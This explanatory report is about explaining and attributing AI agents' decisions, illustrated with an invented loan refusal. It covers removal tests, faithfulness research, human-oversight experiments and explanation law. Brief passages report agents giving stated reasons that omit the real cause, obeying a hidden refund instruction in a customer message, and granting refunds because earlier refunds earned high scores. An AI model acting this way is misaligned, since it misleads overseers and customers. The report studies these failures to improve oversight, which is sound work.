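- a decision rationale, which is a short summary of why the agent gave this answer
- supporting data points, which are tool results rewritten as readable statements and ranked by score
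- relevance indicators, which label each source High (0.70 or more), Medium (0.40 to 0.70) or Low (below 0.40).

Users can also exclude a source and run the agent again.

No language model judges the sources. The software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists to see how similar two texts are. It combines four signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
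|---|---|---|
| Final answer similarity (FA) | How similar the source is to the agent's answer | 0.40 |
| Average relevancy (AVG) | How similar the source is, on average, to the agent's reasoning steps | 0.30 |
| Persistence (PERSIST) | The share of reasoning steps whose similarity to the source is above 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Structural proximity (DEPTH) | 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of reasoning steps above the source in the record of the run | 0.10 |

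The score for a source is:

S = 0.40 × FA + 0.30 × AVG + 0.20 × PERSIST + 0.10 × DEPTH

If the record has no reasoning steps above the source, AVG and PERSIST are zero. The software then shares out their weight between the other two signals:

S = 0.80 × FA + 0.20 × DEPTH

In one demonstration, an agent advised a fictional student to become a policy analyst. His social media suggested an interest in politics, but his degree and projects were mathematical. The social media profile had an FA of 0.68, a DEPTH of 1.00 and no reasoning steps above it, so its score was 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.74, or High. DEPTH is always 1 for a source like this, so its score depends only on how closely it resembles the answer.

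To check the rankings, the researchers removed the top-ranked source and ran the agent again, then did the same with the bottom-ranked source. They measured how similar each new answer was to the original, so a lower figure means a bigger change.

| Scenario | Similarity after removing the top source | Similarity after removing the bottom source |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment advice | 0.78 | 0.93 |
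| Travel planning | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Removing the top source changed the answer more than removing the bottom one in all three scenarios. In the career case, removing the top source switched the recommendation to data scientist. But the scores did not predict the size of the effect well. The four investment sources all scored between 0.66 and 0.70, yet removing the top one changed the answer far more than removing the bottom one. The researchers do not report how much the answer differs between two runs with nothing removed, so some of each change may be ordinary variation between runs.

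Fifty people tried the display, and 46 gave it a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranked evidence had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. All 25 professionals and 21 of the 25 students approved. The other four students found the breakdown of signals hard to interpret. The question combined understanding with trust, and nobody used a version without the display, so the ratings don't show that the display helped people judge the advice better.

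The professionals were software engineers and AI practitioners, and the students studied computer science or related fields, so the ratings are weak evidence about non-technical users. The scenarios used invented data and one older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anbalagan and colleagues also state that the scores are "not causal attribution", so a score of 0.70 does not mean that a source contributed 70% of the answer, although the name "influence score" suggests that it does.

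In the case of the refused loan, the agent's stated reason mentions only the late payment, so the credit file would probably resemble the answer more than the income note does. The display could then rank the credit file first even if the income note had caused the refusal. A resemblance score is likely to miss the real cause when the agent's answer omits it.

### Sources that matter without looking relevant

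A source can also matter because of what it leads the agent to do next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. When the agent was asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, an early search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed that name for its next search.

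The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from that point. They compared the harm from each deletion with how much the document helped a fresh reader, meaning another run of a language model that saw only the document and the question. Across 23,322 observations, the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. The search system's relevance scores were also almost unrelated to the harm (−0.016). About 36% of the documents gave the fresh reader no help but made a difference to the agent's run.

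The 36% figure is less reliable than the correlations. The fresh reader could rarely answer from any single document, so nearly all the documents looked useless. Deleting a document also made the final answer slightly better on average, which suggests that some of the apparent effects were chance. The agent used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers don't claim that the figures hold for other agents.

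### A removal test on the refused loan

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a removal test. When the researchers asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program, it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had been misleading it.

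The lender can do the same with the loan application. Suppose it runs three versions of the application 20 times each, keeping everything else the same. The results here are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Version | Refusals | Drop in refusals | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application as it stood | 17 of 20 (85%) | | |
| Income corrected to $2,900 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 65 points | 42 to 88 points |
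| Late payment removed | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 points | −15 to 35 points |

The interval is a range of plausible values for the true drop. With p₁ and p₂ as the two refusal rates and n as the number of runs per version, the usual approximation is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the corrected income, this is 0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/20 + 0.20 × 0.80/20), or 0.65 ± 0.235. The approximation is crude with only 20 runs but good enough here.

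The income figure clearly mattered, since even the low end of its interval is a large drop. The late payment is harder to judge because its interval includes zero. Removing it may have made no difference or may have cut refusals by as much as 35 points. If the same percentages held over 200 runs per version, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 18 points.

The agent's stated reason, the late payment, is therefore a poor explanation of the refusal. The lender could not detect an effect from the late payment, though it may still have played a part, and the agent left out the income, which had a large effect. The lender can say that correcting the income made more difference than removing the late payment, because the results for the two changed versions differed by 55 points, with an interval of about 29 to 81. It cannot say that income was the only cause, because it did not test the account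 history or the policy.

The lender also cannot promise that it would have approved her at $2,900, since the agent still refused in 4 of 20 runs. It can say that the agent usually approved the same application with the correct income. The law determines what a formal refusal notice must contain. The agent also approved the unchanged application in three runs, so her result depended partly on chance, and explaining the decision to her will not fix that.

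### Predicting the agent from its explanation

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps a reader predict what the agent would do if the inputs changed. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. According to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a good explanation should let people predict the model's answers to new inputs, and those predictions should be right.

The agent said it refused the loan because of the late payment, but that explanation does badly on this test. Someone who believed the explanation would expect the agent to approve the application with the late payment removed, but it still refused in 15 of 20 runs. They would also expect a refusal with the income corrected, but the agent approved in 16 of 20 runs. An explanation that mentioned the income figure would have led to better predictions.

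Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models. A model first answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

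Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation closes 6 points of a 20-point gap to perfect prediction, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for some of the remaining gap, but not most of it in the two models tested for this.

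However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Models' explanations of their own answers also produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt, each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The experiments differ too much to settle whether models have this advantage.

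These results are a fair argument against dismissing every explanation an agent gives, but a customer cannot tell from an average gain whether her own explanation is one of the misleading ones. Most of this evidence comes from models acting as readers, although *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also included human users. A prediction test is most useful when nobody can rerun the case, because the result of a rerun by the lender is better evidence than anyone's prediction.

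### Removing concepts inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal state. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used this approach to test written reasoning. They had a model answer a question directly, and then again after writing out its reasoning. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the model's internal state into many separate features, which the researchers treated as concepts. They found the concepts that were active both times, removed them from the direct run and measured the effect on the answer:

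Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

A large Δp means the answer depended on concepts the model also used in its written reasoning. A value near zero means the written reasoning may be an after-the-fact justification.

Across five models and four sets of questions, the concepts in the two runs generally overlapped well, but overlap was a poor guide to Δp. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to have an above-median effect. Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of other active concepts, which had almost no effect. In example cases, some of the concepts that mattered did not appear in the written reasoning.

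Resemblance was therefore weak evidence of cause inside these models too. All five were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the results varied with the layer the researchers examined. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers. The researchers also used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. A lender that rents its model cannot run this test because it has no access to the model's internal state.

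Access to a model's internal state may not be enough to show which inputs changed its decision. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model three tools for reading another model's internal state, and none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

### What can go wrong with a removal test

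Random variation is the most basic problem. Shah notes that a hosted model can respond differently to the same prompt even with its randomness setting at zero, and some current models don't offer the setting. If the lender had run each version of the loan once, it could easily have got an approval by chance after removing the late payment, and concluded that the late payment had caused the rejection. The unchanged case therefore needs as many runs as the changed ones.

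Restarting an agent partway through can also make an unimportant early step seem to matter, because every later step may turn out differently too. Shah proposes looking for the last step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In his example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey it and then makes the refund, so the step to blame is the decision to obey rather than the tool call that carried it out.

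More runs do not correct a mistake in the set-up. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which replays software-writing agents, warns that averaging generally cannot remove a systematic shift in the results. If the lender has changed its policy since the refusal, all 60 runs will use the wrong one, and the intervals will look just as good.

Some inputs affect a decision only in combination. Suppose an agent refuses an application only if the applicant has both a low income and a late payment. Correcting either one prevents the refusal, so each seems fully responsible and the two effects add up to 200%. Shapley values solve this by averaging an input's effect over every combination of the other inputs, which here gives each factor half the responsibility. Shah tested the method on an artificial case in which two steps jointly caused a failure. Those steps received scores of 0.44 and 0.45,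 and an irrelevant third step received about zero. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to an agent's tools, and its method ranked the expected tool first in 86% of its test questions.

The opposite problem arises when two sources contain the same information. Removing either one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of removing one piece at a time. If the lender's agent had also stored the note "low-income customer", correcting the $2,100 figure alone might not have changed the decision. The lender should therefore change related memories together. It could also run a fourth version, with the income corrected and the late payment removed, to see whether the four remaining refusals disappear.

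A change can also create a case that would never occur. Mayne and colleagues criticised earlier tests that inserted random words or produced medically inconsistent patients, and took their changed cases from real data instead. For the loan, deleting the income note would be a poor test because the application left income blank, so the agent would have no income figure and might refuse for that reason. Correcting the note to $2,900 gives a realistic case and answers the question the customer cares about. Each version should also change only one thing unless the lender means to test a combination. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that altered several things at once, because nobody could tell which alteration had caused the result.

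Running the loan agent 60 times with live tools could put 60 more searches on the customer's credit record and send her 60 letters. Shah excludes tools with real side effects from his method and uses simulated ones. The lender can save the original tool results and replay them during the test, while blocking any call that writes data or sends messages. If a changed input leads the agent to make a new call, the lender has no saved result for it and must either supply a realistic one or exclude that run and report the exclusion.

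The cost depends on how many inputs the lender tests. Testing each of the four sources 20 times, plus 20 unchanged runs for comparison, would take 100 runs. Karvonen and colleagues report that an automated investigation with 5 to 15 experiments costs about $1 to $2, but most of their cases were ordinary chat conversations. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would cost much more to test.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by showing the model an agent's history one piece at a time and recording how much each piece raises the probability of the final action. The method then removes sentences from the most influential pieces. In one of the paper's eight constructed cases, a customer asked for news of a delayed parcel and the agent gave a refund. The method traced the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. The method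 requires the model's probabilities, which companies that rent a model often cannot get.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the effect of every small piece of a long prompt. Testing each piece directly takes one model run per piece. With this method, the number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. The method relies on an assumption about how stable the model's behaviour is, and the paper tests it only on a small retrieval task.

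If the provider replaces the model before a customer complains, a new test shows only what the new model would do with her application. The lender should therefore record the exact model version with the decision, along with the prompt, memories and tool results, and run the test while that version is still available. If it has to use a newer model, it should tell the customer so and not present the result as the cause of the original refusal.

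## Testing whether the explanation helps people judge the agent

After rerunning the loan application, the lender can write a letter that mentions the old income figure, but it still does not know how customers will respond. Some may accept a refusal they should contest, and others may contest a correct one. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The lender has to test the explanation on people to find out whether it achieves this.

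Such a test cannot replace the removal test, because readers may find an unfaithful explanation as convincing as a faithful one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with faithful ones, at least when they saw each answer alone.

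### Setting up the test

1. Recruit people like the real readers. For a refusal letter, that means adults who borrow money, not the lender's staff or software engineers.

2. Choose past decisions that staff have checked, with about as many wrong ones as right ones. If nearly all the decisions were right, people who accepted everything would score well whatever the explanation. The mistakes should also vary in how easy they are to notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people check an agent's programming work, gave participants tasks with no defect, a blatant defect or a silent one. In the loan test, a letter with another customer's name would be a blatant defect and a two-year-old income figure a silent one.

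3. Divide the readers into groups at random, and show one group the decision with no explanation. Without this group, nobody can tell whether the explanation helped. The ratings of Filtered Decision Logs had this gap.

4. Ask for a decision before asking for opinions. Each reader should say whether the lender's decision was right, and only then rate the letter. They should judge invented customers' applications and earn a small bonus for each correct judgement, because someone who has just lost a loan has a reason to call any refusal wrong.

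5. Record what readers did as well as what they decided. *Looks Fine to Me* separates perceived oversight (how careful and successful people thought they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to find or weigh further evidence) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). Effective oversight matters most to the lender, but the other two help explain a failure. A reader who never opened the enclosed income note needs a different letter from one who read it and saw nothing wrong.

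Small tests can easily miss a real effect. A rough formula for the number of judgements each group has to make is:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average acceptance rate and d is the difference the lender wants to detect. The constant 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a drop from 55% to 45% in the share of wrong decisions that readers accept, each group has to judge about 390 wrong decisions. That takes nearly 100 people if each sees four wrong decisions, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar.

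### Three measures of reliance

Readers' decisions give three simple rates:

- Acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / all right answers
- Acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers
- False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Suppose readers judge 100 right decisions and 100 wrong ones, and accept 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Of the 140 decisions they accept, 60 are wrong, so false trust is 43%.

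False trust is the easiest of the three rates to misread, because it depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only 10 of the 200 decisions had been wrong, the same readers would have accepted about 152 right decisions and 6 wrong ones. False trust would be 6/158, or about 4%, even though the readers would be no better at spotting mistakes. The measure is therefore useful for comparing explanations within one test, but not tests with different shares of wrong decisions. A reader who accepts almost nothing can also have low false trust, so the lender should report all three rates.

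### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment for people who could follow an explanation but not check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

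The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One showed only the answer, and the others added R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, arguments that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
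| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, while the two groups accepted about the same number of wrong answers. People who read one-sided arguments accepted more answers, both right and wrong. People who read arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers.

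Some claims in the paper's text contradict these figures. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, but false trust was highest with no explanation. They also write that only arguments for and against reduced false trust below that level, but all four displays did. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little about the subject to judge it. The other groups had the same kind of background, so if this is right, the explanations helped them.

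The significance tests support less than the paper's text claims. The researchers compared every other display only with the arguments for and against, so they never tested traces against no explanation, and they did not test false trust. Two of the results on people's judgements were significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times higher with one-sided arguments than with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017), and the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with no explanation than with arguments on both sides (p = 0.032). The paper reports 15 such comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many. The simple difference in accuracy between arguments on both sides and no explanation was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

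The interval formula used for the loan reruns gives a rough estimate for the comparison the researchers left out. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points, with an interval of about 2 to 27 points. The true interval is probably wider, because the formula treats four answers from one person as if they came from four people. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 points but not one of 7. The experiment gives some reason to prefer arguments on both sides to arguments on one side, but no good evidence that showing a trace is worse than showing nothing.

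### Explanations that people like

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether the reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes in 83.0% of responses for one-sided arguments, the highest share of any display, and in 56.5% for R1's own traces, the lowest. But another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments from the question and the answer alone, so they could not have shown how R1 reached its answer. A lender that chose its explanation by this question would pick the one-sided arguments, even though their readers accepted the most wrong answers.

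Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so this difference does not mean that confusing explanations are better.

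Raw traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 25 people to rate each of four kinds of reasoning text on a scale of 1 to 5. R1's raw traces scored 3.46 for whether readers understood the reasoning, and summaries of them scored 4.55. For mental demand, the traces scored 4.65 and the summaries 2.87. The raters did not have to accept or reject any answer, so these scores measure only how easy the text was to read. In the exam experiment, people who read summaries were slightly less accurate than people who read full traces (57.5% and 60.5%), so easier text did not help people judge better there.

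A more elaborate design had the same result. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, broke a model's reasoning into steps, each with a goal, assumptions and a result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. In an online experiment, 37 people used this version and 43 saw ordinary reasoning. Both groups checked four school-level word problems, two of which the model had got wrong.

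The structured version scored higher for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 on a scale of 1 to 7) and ease of use (6.09 against 5.69), and both differences were significant. But its users judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, and they were less successful at getting the model to correct its mistakes. Neither difference was significant, so the design may not have harmed judgement, but there is no sign that it helped. The structured reasoning was also about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out its benefits.

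Lower trust does not guarantee more careful behaviour either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits a model's answer about scientific papers into single claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant findings that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this tool and once with ordinary source citations. They reported significantly less trust in the model when using PaperTrail, but changed about as much of its text as they did with ordinary citations.

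The researchers measured reliance by edit distance, which is roughly the number of characters a person adds, removes or replaces. This doesn't show whether people corrected the right things, because correcting a false number adds little to the total, while a change of style can add a lot. Participants also worked under time pressure and found the display cluttered, so they may have noticed problems and left them alone. Similarly, a loan customer may doubt a letter but have no time to find a payslip.

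### Errors that readers overlook

Readers notice some faults in an explanation much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each, such as whether the behaviour in a picture was acceptable, together with a model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one kind of error into the rest, then asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

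| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About 60% of readers did not report the missing step. The loan agent's stated reason similarly mentions the late payment but omits the income note. A customer may find this omission even harder to spot because she doesn't know the note exists. Park and colleagues also asked people to look for errors, which a refusal letter doesn't do.

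The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, making some of it confident, with phrases such as "it is evident that", and some neutral. The odds that a reader reported an error were about 39% lower with the confident tone, but agreement with the judgement and trust in the system stayed about the same. A lender that surveyed only trust would not have noticed the effect.

Park and colleagues conclude that people often equate trust with agreement and overlook flawed reasoning. People who agreed with a judgement tended to trust the system much more (a correlation of 0.82) and to report errors less often. But average trust still fell by about a point on the seven-point scale when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. Moral questions also have no answer that everyone accepts, so agreeing with a moral judgement is not a mistake in the way that accepting a wrong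 income figure is.

### Checking what an agent did

All these experiments used single answers or short texts, but checking an agent's work can mean going through dozens of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

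In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked the results. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts and a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten. They failed in ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of those, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find one, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the display, which showed three items in the basket when there were only two.

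For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answer was correct. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a text with citations that linked its statements to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

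| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible. The flowchart shows only the process, which may be why it did worst. An agent can take every step a careful person would and still misread a price. But the evidence is thin because each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. Participants ranked Magentic-UI's full display best for checking, although people had missed many errors with it in the first study.

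The third study tested a finished interface built around requirements and assumptions. The researchers report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People found errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). For an approver, the faster checking may not be worth the misplaced confidence, since someone who wrongly feels sure has less reason to look again.

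The participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company and knew about agents, so lay users might well do worse. The studies also required them to examine the agent's work, which people often don't do otherwise. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention. One said that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

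Even someone who notices a problem may be unable to correct it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for people to supervise agents that operate a computer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. An organisation should therefore not assume that a person who must approve each payment will catch and correct the bad ones.

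### Why the results differ

The experiments produced conflicting results on whether explanations make people accept wrong answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) used general-knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. According to Palod and colleagues, that study found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the exam experiment, one-sided arguments had an effect similar to that of the explanations in Kim's study, but traces raised acceptance only of right answers.

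Part of the difference may come from what readers already know. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. When participants said yes, they correctly judged 80.0% of answers shown without an explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. When they said no, they correctly judged only 46.7% of answers without an explanation, and between 51% and 59% with one. These subgroups are small and based on people's own estimates, but the results suggest that explanations help most when readers cannot solve the problem themselves.

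Readers also need a way to check a claim without relying on the model, which a source gives them and more text from the same model does not. That would explain why sources helped with general-knowledge questions, but being able to check isn't enough. People made many mistakes on the school-level word problems, although they could have worked out the answers themselves, and the researchers who used PaperTrail had the evidence in front of them. Checking takes time and effort, and people may not think it's worthwhile when little depends on the result.

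The loan customer cannot check how the agent weighed her application, but she can recognise an out-of-date income figure and has a strong reason to correct it. This is a good reason to expect specific facts to work better for her than explanations did in the exam experiment, but none of these experiments involved decisions about the participants' own affairs.

### Which designs have support

| Design | Case for using it | Strength of the evidence |
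|---|---|---|
| Sources that readers can open | Less reliance on wrong answers | Fair for factual questions, untested for decisions about the reader |
| Arguments for and against | Fewest wrong answers accepted in the exam experiment | Weak, from one small experiment |
| Requirements and assumptions | Faster checking | Weak, with little gain in accuracy and more misplaced confidence |
| Full reasoning trace | More right answers accepted | Weak, with no formal test against a bare answer |
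| Structured reasoning steps | Higher ratings for usefulness and ease of use | No evidence of better judgement |
| Arguments for the answer only | Highest ratings for helpfulness | Some evidence of harm compared with arguments on both sides |

Warnings are another option, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research in which simple, persistent disclaimers sometimes worked. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also made people rely less on wrong answers, but often slowed them down and did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A general warning on a refusal letter could similarly lead customers to contest sound refusals as well as mistaken ones.

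The lender could test three versions of the letter. The first would contain only the refusal. The second would add the facts the agent used, with a copy of the income note. The third would also state that the decision might be wrong because the income figure is two years old and the application did not give a current one. This third version borrows from the arguments for and against and from the list of assumptions, without asking a model to invent objections.

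To choose between them, the lender should look first at how many mistaken refusals readers accept, and then at how many sound ones they contest. Accepting a mistaken refusal is the more serious error because the customer loses the loan and may never learn why, whereas contesting a sound one takes up some staff time. The lender should therefore accept some unnecessary appeals to catch more of its mistakes, and should decide how many before it sees the results.

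## General legal rights to an explanation of an automated decision

The lender can test which refusal letter works best, but the law may limit what it can leave out. Several general laws give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Whether the loan customer has that right depends on where she lives and on how much of the decision the agent made. (Lenders and hospitals also have duties under rules for their own sectors.)

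### The right in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the EU's highest court treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

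Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her what consequences to expect. Article 12 requires it to use clear and plain language and normally to answer within a month.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this entitled people to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since settled much of the argument.

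### When a score counts as the decision

The first judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

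The CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, and the lender would not usually know it.

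The lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duties in Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

### What the explanation must contain

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that SCHUFA left open how much an organisation has to explain. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, and the dispute continued over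 what it still had to disclose.

The CJEU held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller cannot use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

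The court suggested that an explanation might be sufficient if it told the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender's reruns provide this kind of counterfactual explanation, since the agent usually approved the application with the correct income.

The words "actually applied" also matter for agents, because a lender that copies the agent's stated reason into its letter without checking it may be describing a procedure that it never applied. The case did not involve a language model, though, and the court did not require any particular test. It also has not decided whether "usually approved" is good enough when the same application can get different answers.

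Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the CJEU's solution as a confidential review. The company gives the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides, instead of the company, how much the person may see.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

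The EU's AI Act contains a separate right. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page answers three practical questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who may ask? | A person subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Whom may she ask? | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system |
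| What may she ask for? | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |

The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in recruitment, in education and to assess creditworthiness.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That criticism is fair for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 does not require the decision to be *solely* automated. It can therefore help when a member of staff approves a refusal that an agent recommended, because the customer could ask what the agent and the employee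 each did.

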